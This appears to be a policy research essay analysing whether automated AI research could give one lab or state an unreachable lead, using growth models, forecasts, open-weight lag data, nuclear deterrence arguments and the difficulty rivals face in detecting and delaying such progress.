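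The results depend mainly on three estimates. Davidson and Houlden expect automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. They think software could then become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, though they admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork. Third, they estimate that their version of the returns parameter is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They see about a 60 per cent chance that it exceeds 1, in which case progress would accelerate after the first jump.

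Their parameter is a ratio, λα/β, where α is below 1 to account for the fixed supply of chips. A ratio of 1.2 implies weaker acceleration than an r of 1.2 in the growth equation. If β were 0.5, for instance, a ratio of 1.2 would correspond to an r of 1.1.

| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60 per cent | About 40 per cent |
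| At least 10 years | About 20 per cent | About 10 per cent |

The years in the table are years of overall AI progress, from better software and more computing power combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a company that relied on software alone would need six years' worth of software progress to make three years of overall progress.

Much of the gain comes from the initial jump in speed. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, the company would get eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of progress overall, without any further acceleration. Whether the acceleration sustains itself determines whether the burst fades or grows, and this matters most for the ten-year outcomes.

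The size of the jump is therefore crucial, and the evidence for it is thin. One source is a survey of five researchers, whose guesses about the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at exactly 1, far from both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If large experiments are irreplaceable, the jump would be much smaller. Davidson and Houlden themselves don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

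### How long each generation takes

In the growth equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but a real laboratory has to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and argues that it has been neglected.

If the generation time has a minimum, AI cannot reach infinite capability by any date, because only a limited number of generations can fit before then. Generation times would have to shrink toward zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and can double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink that far.

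That prevents infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises the AI's level by the square of its current level, which corresponds to r = 2. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five generations, or 15 months, it is above 3 million. Ord expects a strong feedback loop to normally produce growth of this general kind, faster than exponential but never infinite. The generation time matters to a rival because it limits how quickly growth can become uncontrollable.

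*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also includes this delay in a model. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the process is self-sustaining.

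Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration could be under way for some time before anyone noticed, including the people doing the research. When the reproduction number first rises above 1, the effect is too weak to distinguish from ordinary progress, and the length of the development cycle limits how fast it can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small gain would take at least 23 months to double, no matter how much research the laboratory did. Burtsev also shows that if laboratories learn enough from each other, the reproduction number for the industry as a whole can pass 1 while every laboratory's own number remains below it.

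### What the laboratories report

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two other models were still ahead, but Google was closer to the front than it had been since February.

*谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, reported that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, attributed the recent jump in the company's models and its faster releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, by which AI systems improve themselves. He added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, because of the danger of losing control of AI far more capable than people.

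Kavukcuoglu may well be right, but a feedback loop can contribute a good deal to progress and still be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so some of the improvement at any laboratory probably came from more people and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own development to one that has fully automated it. An outsider can't calculate r from a short remark by the head of a company.

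Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution to AI research is growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, however, because a company can merge much more code without its research speeding up by the same factor.

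Epoch AI got a more sobering result when it tried to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that it gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. These tasks are quite different from training AI models, so the result has only limited bearing on automated AI research.

Forecasters differ on how far this will go. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on the growth of effective computing power, which counts gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. Experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end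 of 2028 at 60 per cent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is towards the fast end of the range. In Davidson and Houlden's model, there is only about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the group's median scenario.

These forecasts are partly about different events, since Clark's is about automation and the survey's is about acceleration. An AI that can build its own successor would lead to runaway progress only if AI's contribution kept growing faster than the problems got harder, and the data are worst for that part of the loop.

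### Why automation and acceleration can come apart

In about 40 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, progress slows again after the initial jump even though AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, yet progress keeps accelerating if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

The acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and some of those parts have little room left for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Once AI had used up the easy gains, progress would depend on the parts it was worse at improving.

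AI might improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, mathematics and making training more efficient, but more slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could be entirely self-sustaining, since it needs only the abilities that improve AI research. But a laboratory might make very rapid progress on its own algorithms while its AI gave little help with building weapons or planning a military campaign, which affects what a rival has to fear. The gains could still spread to other fields, for instance if the AI discovered how models could learn new skills from very few examples.

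It is therefore plausible but unproven that automated research will keep accelerating by itself. The best estimates are close to the threshold, with margins of error that extend well to either side. There is a better case for the more modest claim that full automation would bring several years' worth of progress in one year, although that too depends on experiments not becoming a severe bottleneck. Even this may be enough to frighten a rival that cannot soon automate its own research or copy the results.

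## Whether the leader's advantage grows beyond a rival's reach

The second premise of the argument for disruption is that once the leader automates its research, its advantage grows until no rival can catch up. That could happen because its lead in time gets longer, or because the lead stays the same length but faster progress widens the gap in capability.

### Two projects on the same path

Suppose the leader and the rival have the same number of chips and both follow the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is how efficiently a project's AI uses those chips. They start from the same level, which counts as 1, but the rival starts three months later. At first, each project improves at a rate that would make its AI ten times as efficient in a year if the rate held steady, which sets k at about 2.303 a year. When r is 1.5, for example, the equation gives

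A = 1/(1 − kt/2)²

where t is the number of years since the project started. Dividing the leader's A by the rival's gives the capability gap. The numbers are an illustration and not a forecast.

| Months since the leader started | Gap if r = 0.5 | Gap if r = 1 | Gap if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.8 | No value |

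At r = 1, three months of progress always multiplies A by the same amount, so the leader stays about 1.8 times ahead. At r = 0.5, progress slows in percentage terms and the gap shrinks, even though the rival stays exactly three months behind. At r = 1.5, the gap starts at a similar size, but by the ninth month the leader can run almost ten times as many artificial researchers as the rival on the same chips. The twelfth month has no value because the leader's A becomes infinite in the equation after about 10.4 months.

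When r is above 1, shortening the lead mostly delays a large gap. If the rival were only one month behind, the gap in the ninth month would be 2.9 instead of 9.7, but it would grow to about 11 a month later.

The gap can widen even if A never becomes infinite. Ord gives dA/dt = A log(A) as one example of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. A project three months behind on that path would also fall further and further behind in capability.

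A large gap can open without self-sustaining acceleration. If AI's efficiency triples every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If automation made both projects progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the initial jump, the same lead would make it 9 times as efficient.

Limits to progress have the opposite effect. Ord points out that explosive growth could be the early part of an S-curve, which eventually levels off. Suppose that in the r = 1.5 case no project can get beyond 50 times its starting level. The leader reaches this ceiling just before the end of the ninth month, when it is about nine times ahead. The rival reaches it three months later, closing the gap. The leader would have a large advantage for a few months, and to make it permanent, it would have to use that time to stop the rival from reaching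 the ceiling. If the ceiling is very high, the leader's peak advantage could be far larger, but on the same path it would be just as temporary.

### Chips, secrecy and interference

The example favours the rival, because a real rival may not be able to follow the same path at the same speed. In the growth equation, a project with more chips has a larger k. Suppose that the rival has a tenth as many chips as the leader and that this cuts its pace of research to just under a third of the leader's, as a crowding exponent (λ) of 0.5 implies. Both start on the same day at the same level, r is 1, and the leader improves tenfold a year. After a year, the rival has improved only about 2.1-fold. The leader also has ten times as many chips on which to run its better AI, so it has about 48 times as much research labour as the rival.

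A rival's lag can be measured in two ways, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes as the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the rival's current level, which is about eight months. The forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current level, which is two years and two months. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because anyone can look up when the leader passed a given score. A forward-looking figure requires a forecast of each side's computing power and talent, and of how much its AI will speed up its research. The argument for disruption concerns the forward-looking gap, which the published figures will understate if the leader is moving faster.

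The American lead in computing power is large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. China also can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and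 each is less powerful.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up by using it more cleverly. Scarcity pushes such companies to take risks on ideas that save computing power, but testing those ideas also takes computing power, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Epoch AI adds that the capability gap could widen as AI does more of the research, even if the gap in chips stays the same, because the leaders can run more copies of better models.

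Secrecy could lengthen the lead further. Today's leaders sell access to their best models, which lets competitors study the models and train on their answers. A company whose AI could do its research would have a reason to keep that AI to itself, because doing so would deny competitors those answers and let the company use all its chips for research instead of serving customers.

The leader can also hold the rival back. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Chinese companies have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. He reports that the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. These measures are much milder than sabotage, but they could have a similar effect on the time lead. If the argument for disruption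 is right, however, lengthening the American lead also gives China a stronger motive to attack the American project.

### Copying and theft

A follower has some advantages because the leader has already found out what is possible, which is often the most expensive part of research. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power for training.

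However, copying ideas has a minimum delay, because a rival that understood a new method on the day the leader released it would still have to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long this might take. A three-month delay is tolerable at today's pace, but a three-month lead produced a tenfold gap in the r = 1.5 case. The leader can also copy the rival, especially if the rival publishes its models.

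A rival can save more by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. A much smaller model from another developer, trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, nearly matched R1 on a mathematics test (94.3 per cent against 97.3) but did noticeably worse on very difficult science questions (62.1 per cent against 71.5). The smallest copies did much worse. Distillation needs little data by the field's standards. About 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI says that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

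Stealing the model would be faster still, because a thief doesn't need to train anything. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, although they add that AI could change this by improving either cyberattack or cyberdefence. Right after the theft, the rival's AI would be as capable as the leader's, but the leader may still have ten times as many chips and so run ten times as many copies. Unless the rival could steal each new version soon after the leader finished it, the gap would open again, and quickly if r = 1.5. Theft is most useful to a rival that has plenty of chips and lacks only the model.

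The rival could also spend more. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more serious about AGI, and thinks Chinese companies could obtain more chips through smuggling, renting and domestic production. It doubts this will narrow the gap much within two or three years and is much less certain about what happens after that.

### How far apart competitors are now

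The most recent figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models limit how far behind a rival state can be, because any government with enough chips can run the best one without stealing a model or developing its own.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, makes the same comparison on cyber capability, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, 8 of them private so that developers can't train their models on the questions. Epoch AI also compares the best American and Chinese models on its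 Capabilities Index.

| Comparison | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, general ability, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Two earlier Chinese open-weight models, cyber capability | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
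| Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| All Chinese models against American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

China therefore seems to be three to ten months behind, depending on the measure. The true figure is probably nearer the upper end for this argument. The lowest figure comes from a general index, but cyber capability is more relevant to war, and the gap there is about twice as long. The difference between public and private test results also suggests that open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, do better on tests they can prepare for. All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private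 models.

The figures also depend on when the gap is measured. A single release can cut the gap by months, and it then grows each day until the next release. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer published it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

The leading American companies are also close to one another. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 8 points above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models were also 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, a gap it equated to about four months. If one company automated its research first, its closest competitors might well be in the same country, and a foreign rival would have to worry about all of them.

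### Whether a large gap will open

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, as it did between 2022 and 2025, when China remained about six months behind the United States. China could also steal technology it failed to develop. Finally, a country's nuclear forces could survive even if its rival's AI were much better.

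The record since then fits the first reason. Raschka's figures for the lag at the time of release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. One would expect the lag to keep growing if the leaders' use of AI in research were already leaving everyone else behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) even finds that the length of the tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

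The unsigned reply, apparently by Khoja, beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that states have less reason to sabotage one another if they can be confident that the gap will stay small. But it argues that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up, as it might during an intelligence recursion. It therefore treats attempting a recursion as a bid for dominance, unlike other kinds of AI development.

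The same lag in months leaves a rival further behind in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, which means that closed models can currently complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubled every month instead of every 5.5 months, and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks 21 times as long.

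Khoja's point assumes a steady time lag, so finding one is weak evidence against it. Wildeford and Delaney's evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research, so it can't show what will happen when they no longer do. But the reply holds only if progress becomes much faster while the rival stays at the old pace or a few months behind. If r is below 1 and the initial jump is modest, a rival a few months behind has little to fear. The case for a large gap is strongest if the leader also has far more chips, since it could then pull ahead in both time and capability. The United States is in roughly that position relative to China in 2026.

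### From better AI to greater power

Even a tenfold lead in AI research is a lead in software, which the leader would still have to turn into something that could defeat an army or disarm a nuclear power.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the leader's advantage could grow beyond a rival's reach. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of AI research labour by 25 every year. Once AI labour matched the human total, it would soon far exceed it, and the world might make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In the paper's illustration, which compresses the period from 1925 to 2025 into ten years, scientists discover nuclear fission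 in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

According to the paper, this research is also likely to lead to explosive industrial growth and to new weapons such as drone swarms and engineered diseases. A country that went through such a decade first could build more of every existing weapon than its rivals and might also have weapons they had never seen. Patell and Guest write that a sole possessor of powerful AI might also be able to launch devastating cyberattacks and spread very effective propaganda abroad.

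At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary technological progress. The coalition that easily defeated Iraq in 1991 had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The leader would need to be two years ahead to gain the equivalent of a 20-year lead. The earlier calculation showed that a country with a tenth as many chips as the leader could fall that far behind, but a rival following the same path three months behind would not.

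The paper predicts the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where researchers have to run expensive or lengthy experiments. Developing many weapons requires such experiments, so the leader's first large advantage would probably be in software, including cyberattack and intelligence analysis.

### Could superior AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

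Fearon's view that a nuclear power would remain safe from conquest holds only if that power can retaliate devastatingly against an attack. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI could take this ability away. They noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war.

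Lalwani described three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to the rival's forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

Submarines are the hardest targets for a disarming strike. They can stay underwater for months, in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers must rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help searchers by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and directing fleets of underwater drones. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy doubted that any method could guarantee finding each submarine.

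Even a high chance of destroying each of a rival's submarines is not enough, because a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the rival had ten submarines at sea, for example, and the leader had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 per cent chance for each, at least one would still survive about one time in ten.

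Missile launchers that travel by road are more vulnerable. AI is already good at tasks like finding a vehicle in a huge collection of satellite images, and anyone can train a system on pictures from military parades. But the countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over its roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites searching for them. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's, so a rival that has fallen far behind could still do it.

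The interview's summary describes a cyberattack on command networks as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive any bomb, but its occupants still need a working connection to their forces. A leader in AI would also probably gain its advantage in cyberattacks first. But Fearon's objection to disarming strikes also applies to a cyberattack, because the leader could never test it on the real networks.

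A leader might combine all three methods. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, the leader's strike destroys or disables 95 per cent of them, and its missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. Three warheads would still get through. Very few governments would accept losing three cities to gain dominance, although one that already believed war was unavoidable might. Patell and Guest argue that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it can tolerate, and they consider it far from clear that AI will make this possible.

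Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argued that a state might not use such an advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years when it alone had nuclear weapons, and its technological superiority did not bring victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban. The nuclear example shows that restraint is possible, but a rival could hardly base its security on it. The other two examples concern governing a hostile population, but a rival might fear something simpler, such as destruction or a demand it couldn't refuse.

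Very fast AI progress is the most serious challenge to their view. Winter-Levy said that the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces military advantages faster than other states can adapt their forces. If it does, a deterrent that was safe a year earlier could become unsafe for a time. Even then, the leader's armed forces would use up part of their lead testing new systems, changing their plans and rehearsing an operation with thousands of steps, none of which could go wrong. A leader three months ahead might not be able to use its better AI to develop a workable first strike before the rival had similar AI to help defend itself, though a leader two years ahead would have a much better chance.

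The rival's ability to adapt also depends on what it can see. Missile defences that covered a continent, or sensors spread across an ocean, would require a lot of visible construction, which would give other states time to respond. But the leader could learn to find a rival's missile launchers by better analysing intelligence it already collects, without the rival knowing that anything had changed.

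## Whether a rival could notice in time and delay the leader enough

Suppose a rival decides to do nothing until the leader has automated its research. It will be in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the leader is out of reach

where the clock starts on the day automation begins. Some of this can happen early, because a rival may see automation coming and a government can make its plans years ahead. But acting in time achieves little if the leader recovers within weeks, so the rival also needs some idea of how long a delay it could cause and what that delay would be worth.

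### What outsiders can see

MAIM relies heavily on states watching each other's chips, computing power and data centres. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, considers these unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. His example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it with much less money and hardware than American companies needed for their best models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A project that kept its best model secret, instead of releasing it as DeepSeek did, would give even less warning. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this lack of warning as one of the main differences from the nuclear age, since great powers may not recognise the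 critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

Arnold thinks China can monitor American progress more easily than the United States can monitor China's. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, which makes them hard to track, but security is lax even at the largest. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but their government has more freedom to watch possible spies. Because the United States is ahead, China is also the one with a reason to spy. Spying has dangers, though. The leader can't easily tell an agent who is checking on its progress from one who is stealing its methods, and either side might spread false reports to seem less advanced than it is.

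Outsiders mostly test models that companies have released. The Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much their results can differ from a company's own. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. A foreign government that relied on the independent tests would have concluded that the trend had not changed.

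Even outsiders whom a laboratory invites in can struggle to tell how much AI is speeding up its research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining this question at the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

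Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might have helped other developers. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. A spy who copied everything the assessors saw would have had the same difficulty, so access to the evidence would only partly help a rival notice a gradual change.

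A rival can learn some things without spies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites Anthropic's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to the work, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. China could therefore have learned from public documents in November 2026 that a leading American laboratory thought AI was speeding up its research. It might lose that source if the United States government took over the work and classified it.

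Public measurements may also be getting less useful. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the trends forecasters extrapolate mostly track what is easy to measure rather than how close AI is to doing AI research.

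### Signs of automation

A rival could look for automation more directly. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which need a company's cooperation. They think outside organisations could start with two of them, using public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. The table lists five of the most relevant signs, with some innocent explanations for each.

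| Sign | Who could see it | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of AI researchers falls | Outsiders, roughly | Staff are leaving for competitors |
| More computing power goes to running AI for the company's own research | Outsiders, roughly | Staff are using AI assistants more |
| Computing takes a growing share of research spending | The company, or a government it reports to | Training runs are getting larger |
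| The same performance takes less and less computing power | Outsiders, for released models | The company is hiring, or copying a competitor |
| AI may take important actions without human approval | The company | The approvals were a formality |

A falling headcount would probably come too late to help, because a company might keep its staff for a while after automating its research. A change in how the company divides its computing power could easily cause a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing power used to run coding models did not mean that it had automated its research. Only an insider can see the best evidence, which is in the last row.

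Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. But combining them takes time, and so does telling whether progress is self-reinforcing or merely fast. According to Burtsev, making that distinction requires estimating, over successive development cycles, how much AI is adding to research and how quickly the problems are getting harder. If each cycle takes six months, comparing just two takes a year.

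Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor a country's computing power without its help. This suggests that the agencies cannot yet do these things well.

### The price of being sure

A rival that acts on weak signs may attack something harmless. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling the best chips and prepares to sabotage the project, when China is really building a nationwide cloud computing service. To avoid that mistake, the rival has to wait for more evidence, which uses up the time it would need to stop a real breakthrough.

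Becoming confident that a leader has automated its research can take months, as an example with invented numbers shows. A rival starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader has done so. Each month it looks for a sign that appears 90 per cent of the time if the leader has automated and 20 per cent of the time if it hasn't. If the sign appears, the probability rises to 33 per cent. A second appearance raises it to 69 per cent and a third to 91 per cent. A government that waited to be 90 per cent sure would need at least three months. In practice it would need longer, because the monthly readings are not independent. For example, a stockpile of chips for a cloud service would look just as suspicious in the third month as in the first.

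The rival could shorten its deliberation by deciding in advance which signs would trigger a response. This wouldn't make the signs any more reliable, and a government that had committed itself to a trigger would find it harder to stop and reconsider. No one has good evidence on how long a government would take to decide to disrupt a nuclear power's AI project, but it seems unlikely to decide within a few days unless it had settled most of the arguments beforehand.

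### Weeks or months

Whether a response that takes several months is fast enough depends on how quickly the leader progresses. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years. They attribute to Abecassis the view that it could take only days to weeks, but Abecassis gives no figure in the MIRI essay and says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Arnold cites Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, which would take minutes, hours or days.

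The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r can show what each view requires. Suppose that AI efficiency triples every year before automation, that automation immediately multiplies this pace, and that the leader is out of reach once its AI is 1,000 times as efficient as on the first day of automation, which is an arbitrary threshold. The table's figures for the jump in pace are the low, middle and high estimates from Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

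| Initial jump in pace | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 years 9 months | 3 years 2 months | 11 months |
| 8 times | 20 months | 9 months | 80 days |
| 32 times | 5 months | 72 days | 20 days |

Most of the times in the table fit Hendrycks and Khoja's range. The time falls to weeks only with both a very large initial jump in speed and strong self-sustaining acceleration. With r at 1.5, automation would have to make progress about 90 times as fast at the start to reduce the time to a single week.

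Even 20 days may be too short, because the equation leaves out the time needed to develop each new AI model. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a gain in research ability can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 2, a thousandfold increase takes ten cycles. To fit them into three weeks, the laboratory would have to complete a cycle every two days. With three-month cycles, the same increase takes two and a half years. An explosion lasting days or weeks therefore requires nearly all the important improvements to work without a new training run. Some do, such as better ways of organising many copies of a model, but it would be surprising if they were enough.

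The weaker part of the months-to-years view is its assumption about how far the leader has to go. Nobody knows what level of AI would put a leader out of reach, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency may be far more than it needs. With an eightfold jump, a tenfold gain would take 96 days at r = 1 and 57 days at r = 1.5. Having months to respond may also help a rival less than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. The six-month response in the earlier MAIM illustration would fit into nine months but not into 80 days. METR's assessment alone took 11 weeks, with the company's cooperation. In the 80-day case, the leader's AI would be about 185 times as efficient by the end of such an assessment, and about three days from the thousandfold mark.

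The rival does have one advantage, because it need not wait for full automation to start preparing. If AI had already doubled the pace of research at one company by late 2026, a government could use the period of partial automation to gather intelligence and plan its response. This would give it more time than the table suggests, although it would still have no obvious point at which to act.

### What a delay is worth

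The strict argument for disruption depends on the rival losing something by waiting. In a simple model, speed alone does not cause such a loss. Let F(t) be the level that the leader's AI has reached after t months, and suppose the rival follows the same path L months behind, so that its level is F(t − L). If someone then halts the leader for d months, the leader's level afterwards is F(t − d). The rival has kept going, so it is only L − d months behind. This result does not depend on the shape of F or the date of the halt.

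The table uses the earlier example, in which r is 1.5, the rival starts three months behind, and each project initially improves at a rate of tenfold a year. It compares a two-month halt early in the acceleration with the same halt much later.

| When the halt begins | Capability gap before | Capability gap after | Remaining time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1 month |
| Month 9 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 1 month |

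The late halt shrinks the capability gap more because the leader is making more progress per month by then. With the early halt, the gap is smaller at first, but it also reaches 2.9 once the leader gets to the level it would otherwise have reached in month 9. Either halt delays the leader's progress beyond that level by two months. The rival therefore loses nothing by waiting six months, and it has six more months to find out what the leader is doing.

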